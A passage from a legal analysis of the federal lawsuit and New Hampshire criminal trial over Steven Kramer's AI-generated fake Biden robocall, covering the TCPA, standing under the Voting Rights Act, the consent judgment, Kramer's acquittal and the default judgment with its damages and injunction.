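McAuliffe never decided Lingo's defenses because the plaintiffs dropped their claims against the company on the day of the ruling. Lingo said it did not choose the recipients, timing or content of the calls. It also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act against the election-law claims. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. Lingo argued that its internet-based phone service qualified and that Kramer had supplied the content.

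Voice Broadcasting and Life also made a TCPA argument based on an FCC consumer guide, which states that callers may make recorded political calls to landlines without the recipient's consent. McAuliffe did not decide whether the Biden call qualified as a political call, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out. The rules require an automated system that lets the recipient opt out by pressing a key or speaking, adds the number to the caller's do-not-call list, and ends the call. A message left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number connected to that system.

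Kramer's message gave Sullivan's private number, and McAuliffe said this plainly failed the opt-out test. He did not discuss the instruction to "press two," and the companies might have tried to prove at trial that it worked. Even if they had succeeded, messages left on answering machines would still have failed the test, because Sullivan's cell phone was not connected to an automated opt-out system.

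### Injury under New Hampshire law

Both New Hampshire statutes allow a person "injured by" a violation to sue. The companies cited *O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party* (2014), in which the state's Supreme Court rejected a candidate's suit over a misleading robocall about him. He had not received the call, and the court held that a missing disclosure was not in itself an injury.

McAuliffe distinguished the case because the three voters had received the fake Biden call at home around dinnertime. The call intruded on their private time, they could not tell who was responsible, and they had no workable way to stop further calls. The New Hampshire Supreme Court had not decided whether that was enough, so he drew on federal TCPA decisions about privacy. He also cited 2003 testimony by a sponsor of the bill that became RSA 664:14-a, who said anonymous robocalls interfered with the quiet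 enjoyment of people's homes.

The harder issue was whether the violations had caused these injuries. In opposing the injunction, Lingo Telecom argued that any harm came from the political message, and that naming Kramer would not have told anyone that they could vote in both elections. The phone would still have rung at dinnertime even if the message had included every required disclosure. The voters' inability to identify the caller is stronger evidence of causation, because it resulted directly from the missing names and the false number. This injury especially supports the caller ID claim under RSA 664:14-b.

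McAuliffe doubted that the League had standing under these two laws, particularly for the claim about missing disclosures. He left the question open because the voters could bring both claims.

### Whether private parties may sue under Section 11(b)

The ruling left open whether the plaintiffs had a right to sue under Section 11(b). The Voting Rights Act expressly lets the attorney general enforce that section but does not expressly let private parties do so. Under the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, courts may recognize an unstated private right to sue only if Congress intended to create both a personal right and a private remedy.

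The US Department of Justice argued that Congress intended both to give individuals a right against voter intimidation and to let them sue to enforce it. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act protects "any person" who votes or tries to vote. Other parts of the act refer to lawsuits by "an aggrieved person" and allow attorneys' fees for winning parties other than the United States, which would make little sense if only the government could sue. The Supreme Court had also allowed private suits under two other sections of the act, in 1969 and 1996, although Congress had named only the attorney general as an enforcer of those sections.

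Lingo and the Coolidge Reagan Foundation disagreed, and the foundation gave the more detailed argument. It argued that Section 11(b), which begins "No person ... shall," commands wrongdoers and does not grant voters a right. It added that the act's criminal provisions list the sections that secure rights, and that the list includes Section 11(a) but not Section 11(b). The foundation also said that the references to aggrieved persons and attorneys' fees apply to suits enforcing the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments, which restrict governments, while Kramer was a private citizen whose call had nothing to do with race. Finally, it argued that the decisions of 1969 and 1996 used a looser approach that *Sandoval* had since replaced.

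The department replied to part of this by noting that Congress had passed the whole act under its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment. Most of the case law also supported the department, which said in July 2024 that the "overwhelming majority" of courts to consider the question had allowed private suits. The foundation's reading of the text is still a serious challenge, because under *Sandoval* what Congress may have expected in 1965 carries little weight. Federal trial courts have ruled both ways on whether private parties may sue.

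| Case | Federal trial court | Private suits allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (2020) | Southern District of New York | Yes |
| *Michigan Welfare Rights Organization v. Trump* (2022) | District of Columbia | Yes |
| *Schilling v. Washburne* (2022) | Western District of Virginia | No |
| *Andrews v. D'Souza* (2023) | Northern District of Georgia | No |
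| *Krabach v. King County* (2023) | Western District of Washington | Yes |
| *Smith v. Montgomery County* (2025) | Middle District of Alabama | No |

In 2025, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, strengthened the argument against private suits in *Arkansas United v. Thurston*. It held that private parties could not enforce Section 208 of the act, which lets voters who need assistance choose who helps them. The court also wrote that the text and structure of several sections, including Section 11, pointed to enforcement by the attorney general. Its remark about Section 11 was not a ruling on voter intimidation, and its decisions do not bind courts in New Hampshire.

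Saint-Marc returned to the question in October 2025, when she recommended a default judgment against Kramer. In her report for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, she explained that only Lingo and the foundation had raised it, and that Lingo's motion ended when Lingo left the case. She noted the disagreement among courts and assumed "without deciding" that private parties could sue. The assumption did not affect the voters' damages, which came from the TCPA and the two state laws, which all expressly allow private suits.

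Nobody objected to her report, and McAuliffe approved it in November. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, he wrote that a party who does not object to an issue at that stage cannot raise it on appeal. Kramer had therefore given up his chance to have a higher court decide the issue in this case.

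## The 2025 endings: a consent judgment, an acquittal and a judgment against Kramer

Voice Broadcasting and Life settled six weeks after McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against them, which left Kramer as the only defendant. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges over the same robocall, but the federal court entered judgment against him in November.

### The consent judgment with Voice Broadcasting and Life

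Lawyers for the two companies and the plaintiffs signed the consent judgment on May 9, 2025, and McAuliffe signed it on May 23. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* gives the approval date as May 29.

In the *Consent Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the companies acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of Section 11(b)," though they had argued only months earlier that it was at most misinformation. They did not admit that it had intimidated anyone or that they had broken the law themselves.

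The companies promised not to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, and they accepted new checks on their clients' calls.

- Clients must sign an attestation for each number they want to display, and the companies must keep these statements in a database. (This is a client's own statement, unlike the A-level attestation that a phone company gives a call.)
- Software must confirm that every scheduled campaign has a valid attestation for its number, and that the client who signed it is the one using the number.
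- An employee must then verify the client and the number, listen to the recording, and approve or reject the campaign. No calls may go out from a rejected campaign until the client or company corrects the problem.
- If the review finds spoofed numbers or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities.
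- A compliance team must be on duty from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Central time, and staff must learn to recognize deceptive messages.

The signed attestation alone might not have stopped Kramer, who could have lied about his right to use Kathy Sullivan's number. The companies do not have to contact a number's owner or check phone company records. Listening to the recording would have been a better safeguard, because a trained employee should notice a president telling his own supporters not to vote. Voice Broadcasting apparently knew enough about the message in January 2024 to suggest an opt-out line but sent the calls anyway.

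The consent judgment has no end date, and violating it can bring penalties for contempt of court. It does not require the companies to pay damages, and each side covered its own legal fees. The terms are much closer to what the plaintiffs had requested than Lingo's dismissal, which imposed no compliance duties. However, they set no deadline for building the software. Their main weakness is that Voice Broadcasting and Life do not have to report to anyone on their compliance, whereas the FCC consent decree requires Lingo to file regular reports. The League would have to learn of a violation some other way before it could ask the court to act.

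### The criminal charges

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, announced criminal charges against Kramer on May 23, 2024, the day the FCC proposed its fine. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), prosecutors identified 13 residents who received the call and charged him with one felony and one misdemeanor for each, 26 charges in all. Five of the residents lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack.

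Kramer stood trial on only 22 charges, covering 11 voters, probably because the trial left out the four charges involving the two Merrimack voters. Belknap Superior Court's September 2024 case summary, *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024), lists the Rockingham and Grafton cases as consolidated with Belknap's but only cross-references two cases with Merrimack's court code. It is unclear what happened to the Merrimack charges.

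The felony was voter suppression, under RSA 659:40, III. Prosecutors had to prove that Kramer knowingly tried to prevent or deter someone from voting through "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information." The attempt was a crime even if the person still voted. Each count carried up to seven years in prison.

The misdemeanor, under RSA 666:7-a, applies to anyone who places a phone call and falsely claims on it to be a candidate for office. Each count carried up to a year in jail. The wording best fits a live caller, but Kramer had neither spoken on the recording nor dialed the calls. The state therefore alleged that he had broken the law either through his own conduct or through that of others for whom he was legally accountable.

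### The trial and the acquittal

Kramer's main defense was that the January 2024 primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it. Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to keep this argument out of the trial, saying it was irrelevant and could confuse jurors. She refused in March 2025 because the committee's actions and Kramer's understanding of them were relevant to his motive and intent (Ramer, 2025, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*). She accepted as fact that the state had held its primary as defined by law, but jurors were free to disagree.

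The defense in effect made two claims, that no election had taken place and that Kramer had believed this. The first is weak, because Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate and the national committee later dropped its threat not to seat the state's delegates. The second was harder to disprove, and it mattered because the felony required Kramer to have acted knowingly. His script partly supports both sides, since it said that listeners' votes would not make a difference on Tuesday but also warned that voting that day would help elect Trump.

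The trial opened on June 5, 2025, in Laconia. Prosecutor Brendan O'Donnell told jurors that Kramer had tried to hide his role by paying for the recording through his father's online bank account and inventing a client's name in an email to a company involved in the calls. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, described the robocall as "opinion and commentary" on the national committee's treatment of New Hampshire and said it had not told anyone not to vote. Several prosecution witnesses contradicted him. One of them, Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?"

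Reid also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message did not name Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. The first point is weak, since the imitation was meant to make listeners think of Biden. Biden's absence from the ballot was a more serious problem for the state, because the law covers only people who pretend to be "a candidate for office."

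Kramer and Sullivan both testified on June 11. According to the Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), Kramer said he had made a New Year's resolution to act on the dangers of AI, and that the robocall was going to be his "one good deed this year." He had no regrets, thought he had probably spurred AI regulation in several states, and was "positive" he had done nothing illegal. Sullivan said Kramer had called her months after the robocall to explain his motive. She did not believe him and thought he had tried to suppress the vote.

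On June 13, the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges. Ramer (2025) wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense's arguments about the primary and the impersonation charge. This was a guess, since the jury gave no reasons for its verdict and no juror is known to have explained it publicly. Formella thanked the jurors for their service and said his office would keep enforcing election laws, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

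### How Kramer defaulted in the civil case

Kramer defended himself in the criminal case but never answered the League's lawsuit. He knew about the suit the day it was filed, March 14, 2024, when he called Sullivan and accused her of being behind it, according to the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs' Unassented-to Motion for Entry of Default Against Steve Kramer* (2024). The plaintiffs still had to serve him, meaning deliver the court papers in a way the law recognizes.

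Serving Kramer with the court papers took almost four months. Process servers tried addresses in New York and Florida, then a house in New Orleans. Kramer told one of them by phone that he was in Europe until May 13. In April, Saint-Marc declined to approve another way of serving him because she could not yet tell whether he was evading service or really abroad. On May 13, he confirmed to another server that he was in New York and said, "Come find me."

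Three days later, a server left the original complaint with Kramer's father in Connecticut, who said his son lived there. When a server returned in June with the amended complaint, the father said Kramer had moved to Louisiana. Kramer told a server by phone that he was "not going to get served anything." The plaintiffs then used a New Hampshire procedure for leaving papers with the secretary of state and mailing copies to a defendant's last known home. They mailed copies to Connecticut and Louisiana, and the Connecticut package arrived on July 8.

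Kramer might have had grounds to challenge the use of the Connecticut address, because Reid had told the state court in June 2024 that Kramer's primary residence was in Louisiana. But Kramer never raised the issue, and Reid had also assured that court that his client wanted "his day in court" and intended to appear in any New Hampshire court that required him. The federal court's clerk, Lynch (2024), found in *Entry of Default as to Steve Kramer* that the plaintiffs had properly served both complaints. On August 29, 2024, he entered Kramer's default, a formal record that Kramer had failed to respond.

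A default does not itself award anything, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment in September. McAuliffe, of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, refused on October 15. He explained that the plaintiffs had not addressed standing, which the other defendants were disputing. If the plaintiffs lacked standing, the court had no power to rule against Kramer either. A ruling that the complaint failed to state a valid claim against the companies could also have undermined a judgment against him. The plaintiffs also had not shown why the court should issue a final judgment against one defendant before resolving the claims against the others.

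McAuliffe's March 2025 ruling and the settlements removed these obstacles, and the plaintiffs tried again. Saint-Marc held a hearing on September 9, 2025, which Kramer did not attend. On October 17, she recommended a judgment against him on all four claims. He did not object within the 14 days allowed. McAuliffe approved her recommendation in a November 20 order for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

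### Why the acquittal did not protect Kramer

Saint-Marc addressed the acquittal in a footnote to her report for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. She wrote that it did not prevent the plaintiffs from suing under different statutes with a lower standard of proof. The prosecutors had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil plaintiffs normally have to show only that their claims are more likely true than not. A civil court could therefore properly hold someone liable on the same evidence even after a jury had acquitted them.

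The difference in statutes mattered most for the telephone claims. The TCPA claim did not depend on whether Kramer meant to deter anyone from voting or whether Biden was a candidate. Kramer had not dialed the calls, but Saint-Marc held him responsible because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents. The message violated RSA 664:14-a by not naming its sponsor or who paid for it, and it fell under RSA 664:14-b because it discussed both Trump and the Republicans.

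The Section 11(b) claim was closer to the voter suppression charge, since both concerned an attempt to keep people from voting. The lower standard of proof would have helped the plaintiffs at a trial, but because Kramer defaulted, they never had to meet it. When a defendant defaults, the court takes the complaint's factual claims as true and decides whether they amount to a violation. McAuliffe had already ruled that the facts alleged in this complaint would violate Section 11(b) if proved. Saint-Marc still had to assume that private parties could sue under the section.

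The federal judgment does not contradict the acquittal. The jury heard witnesses and found that the state had not proved its charges. Kramer presented no defense in the federal case, so the court never weighed one against the plaintiffs' evidence.

### The damages

The three voters, Marashio, Fieseher and Gingrich, were each entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two New Hampshire laws. Saint-Marc recommended tripling each voter's $2,500 to $7,500 because Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly. The total was $22,500, plus interest from the date of judgment.

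Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's forfeiture order, which she called "persuasive evidence," to show that Kramer had acted knowingly. The order's findings about his intent concerned a different law but the same conduct. The FCC had also noted that he acknowledged, without regret, that people might have felt "disenfranchised."

Saint-Marc could have awarded less than triple the whole amount. Once a court finds a willful or knowing violation, the two New Hampshire laws require it to at least double the damages, but the TCPA leaves any increase to the judge, so the lowest possible award after that finding was $4,500 per voter. The League's two organizations received no damages, and the judgment does not include the punitive damages or attorneys' fees the complaint requested.

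### The permanent injunction

When Saint-Marc recommended against a preliminary injunction in September 2024, she saw little risk of another fake robocall, partly because Kramer was under indictment. A year later, she found that he was likely to repeat his conduct "given his attitude." His acquittal had since removed the restraint of the indictment, though she did not mention this. In 2024, she had also thought that money could cover the League's costs, but she now counted the likely diversion of staff and resources as irreparable harm.

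The injunction permanently bars Kramer from five kinds of conduct anywhere in the United States.

1. He may not organize a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that intimidates, threatens or coerces registered voters, or tries to, so that they become afraid or reluctant to vote.
2. He may not use or commission an automatic dialing system, as the TCPA defines it, to make election calls with a recording convincingly altered to make someone appear to say something they did not say, unless that person has expressly consented.
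3. He may not cause a caller ID service to knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate information on election calls.
4. He may not deliver a prerecorded political message, or knowingly cause its delivery, unless listeners learn within 30 seconds whom the call is for and who is paying, including the name of any treasurer.
5. He may not knowingly misrepresent the origin of a call that supports or opposes a party, measure or person in an election, or that contains information about a candidate or party.

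The ban on altered recordings avoids the term "AI-generated," which the plaintiffs had failed to define in their earlier proposal. But it refers to automatic dialing systems, a term the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Kramer had supplied a list of selected voters, so a repeat of his call might not violate this part of the injunction, though it would probably violate others. The caller ID ban is stricter than the Truth in Caller ID Act because it does not require an intent to defraud or cause harm.

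The plaintiffs had also wanted a general order forbidding Kramer to violate Section 11(b), the TCPA's robocall provisions or the two New Hampshire laws. Saint-Marc refused because such "obey the law" orders are usually too vague. The plaintiffs cited a securities case, *SEC v. McLellan*, in which a judge had approved a similar order. But the defendant in that case, unlike Kramer, had agreed to the order in a settlement, and the order specified the forbidden conduct. Saint-Marc added that the TCPA lets a private plaintiff seek an order against "such violation," which she read as the violation in the lawsuit, not any breach of the statute.

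Saint-Marc also had to justify the injunction's nationwide reach. In June 2025, the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA*, a case over President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone. It also held that an injunction should be no broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. She reasoned that complete relief for the national League required a ban in every state, even though Kramer's calls had gone only to New Hampshire.

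That reasoning is fairly strong for the ban on intimidating robocalls, because the national League helps voters across the country and the order binds only one man. It is weaker for the fourth and fifth bans, which make Kramer follow New Hampshire's rules everywhere. All three voters live in New Hampshire, and McAuliffe had doubted that the League had standing under those state laws. Saint-Marc wrote that the court had already found standing, without mentioning McAuliffe's doubt.

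### Payment and enforcement

The League of Women Voters announced that the November order "concludes the case," though the court can still enforce it. Before the end of 2025, Insurance Journal reported that Kramer was defying the court order. As of early December 2026, there is no known record of a payment to the voters, an appeal or a contempt proceeding, and Free Speech For People's case page mentions none.

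The $22,500 is legally harder to ignore than the FCC's $6 million fine, because the voters already have a court judgment. The debt accrues interest, and they can ask a court to help collect it from Kramer's property or income. If he breaks the injunction, they can ask the federal court to hold him in contempt.
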